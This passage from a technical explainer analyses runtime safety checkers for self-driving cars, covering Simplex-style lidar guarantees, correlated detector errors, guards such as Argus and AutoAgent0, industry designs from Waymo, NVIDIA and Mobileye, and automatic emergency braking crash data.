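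The guarantee covers stationary obstacles, and those moving away, that are at least as tall as a minimum that regulators would have to set. It also requires that:

- The lidar beams return from the first solid thing they meet. Fog, rain, dust and smoke can prevent this, as can very reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces.
- The obstacle is wide enough for a beam to hit it, about 17 cm at 75 m.
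- At least one beam hits the road in front of the obstacle. For the Waymo layout, this excludes anything closer than 6.7 m, so the car needs extra short-range sensors.
- Data pass between the components on time and without loss.
- The car stays below a speed limit.

The speed limit is

v_max = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

where a is the car's braking, L is the delay, and D is the distance at which the lidar is certain to detect the smallest obstacle that counts, less a safety margin. In the simulations, a was 7.5 m/s², L was 0.01 s and the obstacle was the back of a saloon car, 0.75 m high. The limit came to 17.71 m/s (64 km/h). This implies a D of only about 21 m, although the simulated lidar had a range of 100 m, because its 32 beams spread apart with distance.

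The value of L covers only a short computing delay. With the 0.4 s delay from the earlier braking example, which includes brake response time, the limit falls to 15.0 m/s (54 km/h). Bad weather also lowers the limit. Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze cuts the lidar's range tenfold and dense fog a hundredfold. In haze, the simulated car's range would be 10 m and its limit about 44 km/h, even with the short delay. In dense fog, the range would be 1 m and the lowest beam would no longer reach the road, so the guarantee would not hold at any speed. The car must also know how bad the visibility is, which Bansal and colleagues leave to other methods.

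The proof covers only the step that separates obstacles from the road. The complete algorithm also groups points and filters out noise to reduce false alarms. An error in those steps could remove a real obstacle that the proven step had found.

### Results on recorded and simulated roads

Bansal and colleagues ran the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's dataset. The scenes contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk, and an automatic comparison counted 7,402 of them as detected. They examined the other 163 by hand and concluded that the detector had found them all. In 153 cases, the label was larger than the object or in the wrong place, and in 10 the detector had split one vehicle in two.

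The same vehicle appears in many successive frames, so the 7,565 cases are not independent. If they were, finding no misses would support a miss rate below about 1 in 2,500. The scenes also contained none of the bad weather that breaks the first condition.

The researchers tested Perception Simplex in simulation, with a stationary car 10 to 100 m ahead and the automated car approaching at 5 to 40 m/s. They deleted the obstacle from the neural network's output and compared the outcomes with those of a car that braked from the first instant. Below 17.71 m/s, the outcomes were identical, including some collisions, since a car at 15 m/s cannot stop in 10 m however early it brakes. Above that speed, Perception Simplex had more collisions than the car that braked immediately.

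The checker guards only against missed obstacles. If a deer jumps into the road and the network misses it, the checker brakes. Once the network detects the deer, the checker releases the brakes, even if the car then hits it, because the doer may have rated swerving into other traffic as worse. This release resembles the "all clear" that breaks the first of Sha's conditions. The checker also does not intervene when the doer detects a lorry and still plans a path into it, so the car needs another checker for planning errors.

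### Letting the checker use learned information

*Perception Simplex* reported little effect on speed when the network worked properly, in a single test that began at 1 m/s. However, *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) states that the earlier design's caution can degrade performance substantially even when the network makes no mistakes.

A new design passes information both ways between the doer and the checker. When the checker rejects an action, it sends the doer the limit that the action would break and requests another action. It brakes only if the second proposal also fails. The checker may also use the doer's learned lane detection, although safety standards normally forbid this sharing.

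A dependency graph of the functions determines which learned outputs are admissible. Lane detection and obstacle detection both feed the planner, but neither uses the other's output, so a wrong lane does not corrupt the list of obstacles. The guarantee of Perception Simplex provably still holds under stated conditions on this graph.

The checker and the driving function can make related errors even if they are independent on the graph. Both may use the same camera image, and low sun can cause errors in both at once.

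### How independent two detectors really are

Running a copy of the doer's network on a separate computer does not make the copy's errors independent of the doer's. Engineers can make them independent by varying the training data, the network design, the sensors or the type of algorithm.

Using different training data and designs reduces shared errors less than one might expect. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained image classifiers that differed in training data, architecture and starting weights. The errors of even the most diverse networks had a correlation close to 0.60, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. If two such networks each fail on 1% of images, both fail together on about 0.6%, compared with 0.01% if their errors were independent.

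A special training objective brought the average correlation down to zero, but the individual networks became less accurate. Giving the networks different views of three-dimensional digits, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation more effectively, but Gottschalk and colleagues found that the networks were still far from independent. They used small academic datasets, so the exact figures may not carry over to traffic.

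Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, provide measurements from real roads. They ran a camera-only and a lidar-only neural detector on the same 187,544 labelled objects from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and recorded which detector found each one. The last column below is the share that both would miss if their errors were independent, calculated from the two individual miss rates:

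| Distance | Camera missed | Lidar missed | Both missed | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% |

At every distance, the two detectors missed the same object more often than chance would predict. One likely reason is that some objects, such as a pedestrian mostly hidden behind a van, are hard to detect with any sensor. The rates look alarming partly because they include objects that were detected but located too inaccurately, as well as many distant objects that pose no danger. Stronger detectors would lower the rates. Cao and colleagues did not analyse the effect of weather or light.

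The lidar detector found 42% of the objects that the camera detector missed, and 72% of those within 10 m. It would therefore be a useful but far from complete checker for a camera-based doer. It was weakest on small objects. The camera alone found 16.8% of traffic cones and 13.7% of pedestrians, compared with 2.9% of trucks.

Some designs compare the outputs of two detectors. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (2024) describes a validator that matches the camera's object list with the lidar's inside a safety zone and reports a fault if any object lacks a counterpart. With Cao and colleagues' detectors, about 24% of the objects within 10 m would lack a counterpart, so the validator would report faults far too often for a tolerant checker. It would also miss the 5.2% of objects that neither detector found.

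Most cars combine camera, radar and lidar data into a single world model, which gives up some of the independence that separate sensors could provide. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) gives the example of mud on the front camera's lens and recommends separate sensing systems, such as one based on radar and lidar, that can each operate the car alone. Even with separate systems, faults can enter before the sensor data reach the detectors. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that software faults such as frozen frames and delays corrupt the data before fusion, and that sensor wear combined with bad conditions can look like ordinary clutter.

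Pairing a neural network with a geometric algorithm should reduce shared errors further, because the two fail for different reasons. The network may miss an unfamiliar object, while Depth Clustering would miss a low kerb or a narrow post. Bansal and colleagues expect the combination to resist objects designed to fool a network. They have not measured how often both detectors miss the same obstacle, because they simulated the network's failures by deleting obstacles from its output.

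## Guardrails around end-to-end driving networks

Bansal and colleagues could back up Apollo's neural network with a lidar detector because Apollo's perception software passes a list of obstacles to its planner. An end-to-end driving network may have no such list. In its purest form, it turns camera pixels directly into steering commands, and its intermediate values have no meaning an engineer could check. A checker can still limit what the car does, but it cannot verify that the network has detected the lorry ahead.

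Marco Pavone, who leads autonomous-vehicle research at NVIDIA, has said that end-to-end systems "preclude traditional compositional design and verification", in which engineers verify each part and then combine the results. These networks still need a safeguard. Wang, Lu and colleagues point out in *ARGUS* (2025) that the networks break safety rules even in scenarios very similar to their training data. They perform worse in unfamiliar scenes. *AutoAgent0* (2026), a paper on recovering from such failures, cites an average performance loss of 16.3% across seven driving models on Fail2Drive, a simulator benchmark that puts unfamiliar objects and layouts into known hazards.

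Most research networks are less opaque than the pure end-to-end form. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) explains that their developers add readable outputs, such as detected objects or a map of the surroundings, to make training and debugging easier. A checker can use these outputs, but they come from the network it is meant to check.

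### Where a checker can attach

Developers can attach a checker to an end-to-end network at four points:

- The planned trajectory. Many networks output waypoints for the next few seconds, which a conventional controller follows. A checker can compare the waypoints with the predicted traffic before the controller receives them.
- The choice among candidates. Some networks propose several trajectories and rank them. The checker can remove the unsafe ones and let the car follow the best of the rest, without calling on a fallback.
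- The final command. A checker can limit throttle, brake and steering whatever the network looks like inside. But a single command covers only an instant, so the checker needs other information about where the car is going.
- A second driving stack. A complete conventional system runs alongside the network, and a selector determines which plan reaches the controls.

SafetyNet, which Vitelli and colleagues published in 2021, is an early example of a checker for a learned planner's trajectories. The planner learned from recordings of human driving, and a simple rule-based layer tested its plans for collisions and physical feasibility before the car followed them. Separate perception software supplied the list of road users that the rules used. Later projects have tried to guard networks that do their own perception.

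### Five rules for TransFuser v6

TransFuser v6 combines camera, lidar and radar data and outputs a path and a target speed. In August 2026, Patiño Idarraga and colleagues added a guard at the last step before the command reaches the vehicle, without retraining the network.

The guard works with two numbers. The first, u, is the throttle minus the brake, from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle), and the second, s, is the steering. Five rules limit them:

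- The collision rule blocks the throttle, and then demands braking, when a solid obstacle lies on the planned path.
- The speed rule reduces the throttle above the urban speed limit and brakes gently if necessary.
- The red-light rule demands a stop when the car can no longer continue safely through the junction.
- The pedestrian rule makes the car yield early to anyone who is in the crossing area ahead or about to enter it.
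- The steering rule narrows the permitted steering range as speed rises. Doubling the speed cuts the range to a quarter, down to a fixed minimum.

The collision rule works in four steps:

1. The guard joins the network's planned waypoints into a path.
2. It treats an obstacle as a threat only if the obstacle lies within a corridor around that path. Parked cars at the kerb and oncoming cars on a bend therefore do not cause needless braking.
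3. It looks for obstacles in two ways. One starts from the network's detections and adds speeds from the radar. The other uses the radar alone, which can register a solid object of a type that the network has never learned.
4. It calculates a safe distance for each obstacle, converts it into a limit on u, and applies the stricter result.

For an obstacle that is stationary or moving away, the safe distance is the RSS distance without the allowance for acceleration during the delay. With the figures from the earlier braking example, this gives 24.75 m for a stopped lorry instead of 27.0 m. The guard partly compensates for the shorter distance by blocking the throttle whenever an obstacle on the path is not clearly pulling away.

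The other rules for u compare the car's speed with v_stop, the highest speed from which it could stop in the distance available, d:

v_stop = √(2bd), and u may be at most (v_stop − v)/c

where v is the car's speed, b is its assumed braking and c is a scaling constant. Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s towards a red light, with b at 4 m/s² and c at 5 m/s. At 20 m, v_stop is 12.6 m/s and the network may use up to about half throttle. At 12 m, v_stop has fallen to 9.8 m/s and the guard asks for the lightest touch of the brakes. At 8 m it asks for 40% braking.

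This rule begins to brake only after the car exceeds v_stop. Stopping in time therefore depends on the margin the guard subtracts from the distance, or on brakes stronger than b. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues call the corrections safe by construction, provided that perception is correct. The formula supports this only if the margin is large enough, and they don't prove that it is.

The guard replaces the network's command with the nearest one that satisfies all the rules. This is a quadratic program like those in the filters described earlier, but it is very easy to solve because each rule limits only u or only s. The guard can cut each number down to its strictest limit. If the network asks for a u of 0.6 and an s of 0.2, and the strictest limits are −0.4 and 0.15, the car receives −0.4 and 0.15. The rules for u can never conflict, because none of them requires the car to speed up. However,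 because the rules treat u and s separately, none of them accounts for the grip that braking and steering share.

### What the guard changed

Fail2Drive has 100 pairs of short routes, averaging 219 m. Both routes in a pair contain the same hazard on the same road, but one uses familiar objects and layouts and the other unfamiliar ones. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues ran every route three times. The benchmark's driving score measures progress along the route and subtracts for each infraction, while its success rate counts only the routes the car completes cleanly.

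| | Familiar, no guard | Familiar, guard | Unfamiliar, no guard | Unfamiliar, guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 90.2 | 86.7 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Success rate | 93.3% | 92.3% | 70.7% | 81.3% |

On the unfamiliar scenes, the guard reduced every type of collision, but the car spent much more time going too slowly:

| Share of routes with | No guard | Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 6.3% | 3.0% |
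| Collision with a fixed object | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Collision with a vehicle | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Minimum-speed infraction | 72.3% | 92.0% |

The share of routes that ran out of time also rose, by 5 to 8 percentage points. With 300 runs per condition, the collision figures correspond to a drop from 19 to 9 for pedestrians and from 14 to 10 for vehicles. The drop in vehicle collisions could easily be due to chance.

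The comparison is also weak because Patiño Idarraga and colleagues ran the guarded network themselves but took the unguarded figures from a public leaderboard. The network's weights were the same, but the simulator, the hardware and the random behaviour of traffic may have differed, so the guard may not account for the whole difference in results. This matters most for the small changes, since a gain of more than ten points in the success rate is less likely to come from differences in the set-up.

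The guard also lowered scores on Bench2Drive, whose scenarios the network knows well. The success rate fell from 99.0% to 94.8%, so the car failed on about five times as many routes. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues argue that benchmarks should treat cautious stops and collisions as different kinds of outcome, since a car that crashes late in the route can get a higher driving score than one that waits. That is reasonable for a simulated street, but as the Cruise case and the motorway examples showed, a car that stops in its lane can also put people at risk.

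In one test, the network treated a painted wall as open road, and the guard stopped the car because the radar detected a solid object. In another, the network planned a path into the oncoming lane, and the guard could only stop the car, which then ran out of time. The guard can block a bad command but cannot find a good route if the network doesn't propose one.

Physical limits trigger the guard, as in the Simplex architecture, except that the guard weights its red-light rule by the network's confidence that it has detected a red light, so lower confidence loosens the limit. The guard has little independence because the detections, the map and the waypoints all come from TransFuser v6. Only the radar channel can reveal an obstacle that the network has missed, and it searches only along the network's own planned path.

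The network can also loosen the check. When its waypoints suggest that it is steering around an obstacle, the guard narrows the corridor and lets the manoeuvre proceed. Without this, the car would sit behind every obstacle until the time ran out. But this lets the doer influence the checker, which Sha's first condition rules out, and if the network misjudges the room to pass, the check becomes looser when it should be stricter.

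### Argus and its takeover rule

Wang and colleagues built Argus to check whole trajectories and to drive the car after a takeover. Its perception is also learned, but it is separate from the driving network's. A network called BEVFormer turns images from several cameras into a bird's-eye view, and Argus predicts the motion of the car and nearby road users for the next three seconds. It gradually enlarges the predicted outlines to allow for errors, up to 200% of the original size for other vehicles.

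Argus takes over only after finding hazards in four of its last five checks, and it returns control after 20 clear checks in a row, a form of the hysteresis described earlier. Wang and colleagues tried other settings on ten routes with UniAD, one of the driving networks. Taking over after a single hazardous check caught every violation, but only 30% of the takeovers were necessary. Requiring hazards in eight of ten checks missed half of the violations.

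The car keeps moving during confirmation. Each check took about 0.37 seconds on the researchers' server, mostly to build the bird's-eye view. If each check took as long on a car's computer, four would take nearly 1.5 seconds, and a car at 15 m/s would travel about 22 m in that time.

The fallback plans a path around static obstacles and sets its speed with the intelligent driver model, a standard formula for following another vehicle. Because it can steer around a blockage, it can also rescue a car that has stalled, which braking cannot do. Wang and colleagues tested Argus with three driving networks on 220 routes in simulation:

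| Network | Success rate, alone | Success rate, with Argus | Collisions per km, alone | Collisions per km, with Argus | Collisions per km, with Argus and perfect perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 14.6% | 32.7% | 8.2 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| UniAD | 14.1% | 39.6% | 10.7 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| VAD | 17.3% | 39.1% | 10.7 | 5.2 | 4.1 |

Argus roughly halved the collisions. On 20 longer and harder routes, no car completed a single route cleanly, with or without it.

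Wang and colleagues also offer a formal guarantee that the car is always either safe or about to return to safety, assuming accurate perception and an accurate model of the vehicle. Perfect perception should therefore have removed most of the collisions, but it barely reduced them (last column). Other vehicles may have caused some of these crashes. The larger problem is the fallback, whose speed formula uses a braking rate of 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration of gravity. At that rate a car stops from 15 m/s in 5.6 m, but at the 6 m/s² used in the earlier examples it needs almost 19 m. A fallback with this setting could begin braking too late on a real road.

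Across the three networks, a takeover occurred in the three seconds before 94% of the violations, and 64% of all takeovers were necessary by that measure. Many collisions remained despite the high detection rate, which suggests that recovery is weaker than detection, as in Tsai and Hariri's tests.

### AutoAgent0 and the search for a way out

In AutoAgent0, the driving network proposes several trajectories, a rule-based verifier scores them, and the car follows the best one that passes. If none passes, a vision-language model (a general AI model that interprets images and text) uses the camera view to choose one of 15 manoeuvres, such as waiting, creeping forward, reversing, passing on either side or making a three-point turn. Ordinary code then generates trajectories for that manoeuvre, which must pass the same verifier. If the verifier rejects them, the model receives the reason and tries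 again, up to a fixed limit.

The verifier's score is

score = NC × DAC × TTC_VRU × (5 TTC + 5 EP + 2 LK)/12

and a trajectory passes at 0.43. The terms outside the bracket act as vetoes. NC is zero if the car would hit something within a set time, DAC is zero if the trajectory ends off the road, and TTC_VRU is zero if the car would come too close in time to a pedestrian. The terms inside the bracket count time to collision, progress along the route and keeping to the lane.

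High scores on some terms in the bracket can offset low scores on others. A trajectory that fails the time-to-collision (TTC) test for another vehicle gets zero for TTC, but full marks for progress and lane keeping still give it 7/12, or 0.58, which is enough to pass. The TTC_VRU veto was added to prevent this for pedestrians, but a trajectory that fails the test for a vehicle can still pass unless the collision veto applies. A Simplex checker tests only whether the car can still recover, so progress cannot offset a failed test.

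Each part of AutoAgent0 had a different effect on SparseDriveV2, a camera-only network. The figures are averages over Fail2Drive's familiar and unfamiliar routes:

| Version | Success rate | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With the verifier, and braking as the fallback | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With better scene information as well | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |
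| As above, with perfect scene information | 90.3% | 0.110 |

With the verifier alone, the car avoided most of the collisions but completed slightly fewer routes. Better scene information, including cross-checks between camera and lidar, then improved both results. Recovery manoeuvres let the car complete many more routes but almost tripled the collisions, because driving around a blockage is riskier than staying stopped.

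If the search finds no acceptable manoeuvre, the car brakes. This braking does not have to pass the verifier, and the researchers state that it lacks the assurance given to an admitted trajectory. In the table, the version that always fell back on braking had the fewest collisions, so the lack of a check did little harm in these scenes. It could do more harm where stopping is dangerous.

The results also do not show that the system could work in traffic, because the simulator paused while the car waited for the vision-language model to respond. Requests took a median of 4.7 seconds with Anthropic's Opus 5, the default model, and a car at 15 m/s would travel about 70 m in that time. The researchers acknowledge that a deployed version would need independent low-level safety control during the wait.

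AutoAgent0 is more independent of its doer than the TransFuser v6 guard. In the Fail2Drive tests, its scene information came from an extended version of another driving network, BridgeDrive, which uses lidar as well as cameras. When BridgeDrive was also the doer, it shared much of its perception with AutoAgent0. AutoAgent0 then raised the success rate on unfamiliar scenes by 10 points, from 75.0% to 85.3%, compared with 28 points when SparseDriveV2 was the doer. BridgeDrive also started from a higher success rate, so shared perception may explain only part of the difference.

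### Physical limits or the doer's confidence

AutoAgent0 also compares several ways of triggering an intervention, using SparseDriveV2 on 160 routes with one run each. One monitor slowed the car when the network's scores for its candidate trajectories showed uncertainty. The network completed 63.8% of the routes alone and 46.3% with this monitor. In one case, the warning did not last for the three consecutive updates that the monitor required, and the car hit a pedestrian.

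A confidence trigger can fail when the network misses an obstacle, because the network's confidence need not drop. Nesti and colleagues noted that a printed patch can make a network give a wrong output with high confidence. A physical trigger can catch such an error if the checker's own information is correct.

The same test does not show that physical limits work better. With an RSS monitor, the car completed only 55.6% of the routes. However, RSS did not act as a Simplex checker. Its braking plan replaced the network's plan only if it scored higher on a scale that includes progress, so the car could still follow the network's plan after RSS detected a conflict. This happened in one case with animals on the road, and later braking did not prevent the collisions.

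### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo has the longest record of driverless operation among the companies that describe a checker, with more than 200 million miles by August 2026. Its main model combines a component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions with a vision-language model for rare situations, such as a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. Both feed the World Decoder, which predicts other road users' behaviour and generates the car's trajectories. In December 2025, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* described a "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" that verifies these trajectories.

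Waymo's model produces some readable outputs, such as objects and road features, alongside its internal numerical representations. Waymo says this is partly to support safety validation while driving. The World Decoder also produces signals for trajectory validation. These outputs make validation easier, but if the validation layer relies on the decoder's view of the scene, it shares the decoder's errors.

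In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* described a layer, both independent and "AI-based", that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. The layer uses techniques such as reinforcement learning and "reasoning inspired by Generative AI", and acts as a hard backstop if a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision.

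The stated trigger matches the Simplex design because the layer tests physical limits rather than the driving model's confidence. Using AI in the checker departs from that design unless a simpler, verified component makes the final decision. Waymo may well have such a component but has not described one.

Waymo also reports more than ten times fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. That figure reflects the whole system, including the sensors, the driving model and the choice of roads, so it does not show how many crashes the validation layer prevented.

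### Two driving stacks in one car

In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, NVIDIA's end-to-end network does the core driving, while a conventional driving stack runs in parallel to add redundancy and guardrails. NVIDIA says the redundancy covers sensing, planning and execution. The new S-Class has the same combination, in a version NVIDIA calls "L4-ready", meaning prepared for driving without a human fallback under defined conditions.

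According to a product brief for Halos, NVIDIA's safety system, the conventional stack has its own perception, prediction and planning, and produces a fallback plan. The car follows either that plan or a validated plan from the end-to-end network. The brief mentions "Anomalies and Uncertainty" as well as "Safety Guardrails", so the choice between them appears to depend on both the network's reliability and explicit limits. SelfDrivingCars360, a website on automated driving, describes the guardrails as deterministic, rule-based functions, including automatic emergency braking.

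Constellation Research reported that Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, described a "policy and safety evaluator" that selects between the stacks. In Huang's account, the evaluator lets the end-to-end Alpamayo model drive when confidence that the model can handle the situation is high, and otherwise hands over to the classical stack. If confidence is the main trigger, this design differs from Simplex, and the rule-based guardrails would have to catch mistakes the model makes when confidence is high.

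The fallback differs too, because a classical driving stack is large and typically includes neural networks for perception, which makes it hard to verify. The case for trusting a mature stack can rest instead on a long service record, as with the secondary controller in Sha's Boeing 777 example. Such a stack can also finish the trip rather than stop in a lane. But good performance on its own trips does not prove that it can drive safely from the situations the end-to-end network has put the car in.

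TÜV Rheinland, a testing company, has assessed the safety-management planning for NVIDIA's Level 4 system and the strategy for its verification and validation. This assessment of the plans does not establish that the system has passed verification or validation.

Mobileye combines three components called the primary, the guardian and the fallback. The car follows the primary unless the guardian judges its output invalid, in which case it follows the fallback. This resembles a Simplex system, but all three components can be complex and differ in design, and Mobileye relies on their errors being independent. If each is wrong 1% of the time and their errors are independent, the combination is wrong about 0.03% of the time, because at least two must fail together. If their errors were as strongly correlated as those of the image classifiers that Gottschalk and colleagues tested, most of the benefit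 would disappear. To reduce shared errors, Mobileye also builds one perception system from cameras and another from radar and lidar.

### What Simplex would require of them

The designs compare with Simplex as follows:

| Design | Is the checker verified? | Where its view of the scene comes from | What triggers an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser v6 guard | No | The driving network, plus radar | Physical limits, with a confidence weight for red lights |
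| Argus | Only on paper, with perfect perception assumed | A separate camera network | Predicted collisions, missed stop signals and stalling |
| AutoAgent0 | No | A separate network with lidar, unless it is also the doer | A score that mixes safety and progress |
| Waymo | Not published | Partly the driving model, as far as Waymo has said | Physical limits and traffic law |
| NVIDIA and Mercedes-Benz | Not published | A parallel classical stack | Low confidence, plus rule-based limits |
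| Mobileye | Not published for the whole combination | Separate systems with different sensors | The guardian's judgement of the primary |

The companies' checkers may be better than they appear in this table, because much of the information needed to judge them is not public. No company has published how often its checker intervenes on the road, how many of those interventions are needless, or which hazards the checker has missed. Nor has any company published a proof that its fallback can recover from every state in which it might take over, and the Simplex argument depends on that step. Crash rates for the complete car cannot replace this evidence, because a low rate could mean either that the checker catches the doer's mistakes or that the doer seldom makes any, in which case nobody knows whether the checker would work.

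### The case against a separate checker

Not every developer accepts the need for this extra layer. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi build networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands, and that these companies say their systems are capable of humanlike reasoning. Such a network can still be used with a checker, and Axios does not report whether these companies' cars have one. But the argument for relying on the network also counts against hand-written limits, because rules capture only the situations their writers thought of, while a network can learn from any situation in its data. Waymo also uses a version of this argument, preferring that data rather than "brittle human priors" determine what matters to its driving models.

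Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety requirements at the scale it operates. He said that even the largest AI models make things up, and that a car, unlike a chatbot, cannot try again after a mistake. Axios adds that stricter standards would also favour Waymo, which has years of driving data.

The experiments give both sides some support. The guard made the car fail more often on scenes that TransFuser v6 already handled well. A better network would make fewer mistakes for the guard to correct, but the needless interventions would continue. On unfamiliar scenes, however, the same rules halved pedestrian collisions. A developer who leaves out the guard is therefore relying on training to cover the unfamiliar scenes before the car meets them, and would need an enormous number of miles to show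 that it has.

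## Automatic emergency braking as a checker on the human driver

Most new cars already have a checker, with the human driver as the doer. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) monitors the road and brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted. It is the only design of this kind in mass use, so researchers can judge it by its effect on real crashes. NHTSA's November 2026 press release *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* describes AEB as standard on almost all light vehicles in the United States.

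### From detection to full braking

A typical system works like this:

1. A camera, a radar or both detect vehicles and people ahead, and software picks out those in the car's path or about to enter it.
2. For each one, the software calculates the time to collision.
3. When that time falls below a first threshold, the car warns the driver with a sound and a light.
4. If the driver does not respond, many systems brake partially, which takes off some speed and gives the driver a jolt.
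5. Below a second threshold, the car brakes hard.
6. The driver can usually cancel the braking by pressing the accelerator firmly or steering away.

The time to collision is the gap D divided by the closing speed v − v_f, where v is the car's speed and v_f is the speed of the vehicle ahead. A car travelling at 20 m/s and 50 m behind another doing 10 m/s has 5 seconds, or 2.5 seconds if the other car is stationary.

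Time to collision does not account for what the vehicle ahead might do next. When two cars travel 10 m apart at 30 m/s, the gap is not shrinking, so the time to collision is infinite and AEB does nothing. RSS would classify the same gap as dangerous under any of the assumptions tried earlier.

### The last moment to brake and the last moment to steer

Suppose a car approaches a stationary car on a dry road. It can brake at 8 m/s², and its brakes and steering each take 0.3 s to respond. To get past, it must move 2 m sideways, which the driver can do at 5 m/s². At 20 m/s (72 km/h):

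1. The car covers 6 m before the brakes respond and 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m while braking. The last moment to brake is therefore at a gap of 31 m, or 1.55 s before the collision.
2. Moving 2 m sideways takes √(2 × 2/5) = 0.89 s. With the response time, the last moment to steer is 1.19 s before the collision, at a gap of about 24 m.

For more than a third of a second, the driver can no longer stop but can still steer clear. The time needed to swerve does not depend on speed, whereas the time needed to brake grows with it:

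| Speed | Last moment to brake | Last moment to steer | Impact speed if braking starts at the last moment to steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 km/h | 0.9 s | 1.2 s | no impact |
| 72 km/h | 1.6 s | 1.2 s | 38 km/h |
| 108 km/h | 2.2 s | 1.2 s | 78 km/h |

The last moment to avoid a collision by braking and the last moment to avoid it by steering coincide at about 51 km/h. Below that speed, AEB can wait until the driver can no longer steer around the obstacle and still prevent the collision. Above it, the designers must either let AEB brake while an alert driver may be about to swerve, or accept that braking will only make the impact less severe.

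### Late action and limited authority

Designers have a strong reason to delay automatic braking, because needless hard braking is dangerous. Suppose a car at 30 m/s brakes at 8 m/s² for a shadow, and a driver following 30 m behind at the same speed takes 1.5 s to react and then brakes equally hard. The second car hits the first 3.25 s after the first starts braking, with a speed difference of 43 km/h.

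Missing a hazard is less serious for AEB than for a driverless car. If AEB fails to detect a stopped lorry, the driver can still brake, and the risk is no greater than in a car without AEB, unless the driver has come to rely on the system. The driver also remains responsible for the car. Designers can therefore set the thresholds to avoid needless interventions, even if the system then misses more hazards.

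Carmakers also limit what automatic emergency braking may do. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the City Safety system in Volvo's 2017 XC90. City Safety could prevent a collision with another vehicle at speed differences of up to 31 mph (50 km/h). For pedestrians and cyclists, it worked at speeds up to 43 mph (69 km/h) and could slow the car by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian and 30 mph for a cyclist.

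These choices suit a car with a driver, but a driverless car needs a different checker. The Simplex switching rule requires a takeover while the fallback can still prevent the crash, but AEB may act only after that moment. AEB also lets the doer override it, which Sha's conditions rule out for an untrusted doer. Once AEB has stopped the car, the driver decides whether to move on, pull over or call for help. A robotaxi's fallback must do all of this itself, and the Cruise collision showed that a mistake at that stage can injure someone.

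### What the crash data show

The largest study of AEB is *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data. MITRE, a non-profit, runs the partnership and does the analysis. The study linked carmakers' records of the equipment on 98 million vehicles to police reports of about 21 million crashes in 16 states. About 2.1 million of those crashes entered the analysis, according to Automotive Dive's *AEB tech has led to fewer rear-end crashes*.

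According to MITRE (2025), cars with AEB had 49% fewer crashes in which they ran into the back of another vehicle. The reduction was 46% for model years 2015 to 2017 and 52% for 2021 to 2023. For every 100 such crashes among cars without AEB, the older AEB cars would have 54 and the newer ones 48, or about 11% fewer.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, reached a similar figure in a smaller 2017 study. Cars that warned the driver and then braked had 50% fewer rear-end crashes, and cars that only warned had 27% fewer. Much of the benefit therefore comes from getting the driver to act, which has no equivalent when the doer is a neural network.

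These studies compare cars with and without the equipment, so differences between their owners may account for part of the effect. Police reports also leave out many minor collisions, so a crash that AEB reduces to a light bump may not appear in the data. Needless braking that causes no crash doesn't appear either.

The results for pedestrians are weaker. PARTS found only 9% fewer single-vehicle frontal crashes with people outside vehicles, including cyclists and wheelchair users. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* notes that this was the partnership's first statistically significant result for pedestrian AEB. In 2022, the Insurance Institute estimated a larger reduction in pedestrian crashes, about 27%, but found no evidence of a benefit on unlit roads at night or where the speed limit was 50 mph (80 km/h) or more.

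Darkness matters less for rear-end crashes than for pedestrian crashes. *Largest Government-Automaker Study Shows Forward Collision Warning and Automatic Emergency Braking Reduce* (PARTS, 2022) reports that AEB still performed well in poor light, in bad weather and on poor roads. This is probably because cars have tail lights and reflect radar strongly, while a pedestrian in dark clothes has no lights and reflects radar weakly. Darkness can therefore produce a common-cause failure by hiding a pedestrian from both the driver and the camera that is supposed to catch the driver's mistake.

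### Phantom braking

Drivers call it phantom braking when AEB brakes with nothing in the way. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into 1.7 million Honda cars after 278 complaints of phantom braking. A few months earlier, Tesla had recalled 11,704 cars because a software update could cause false collision warnings and unexpected braking.

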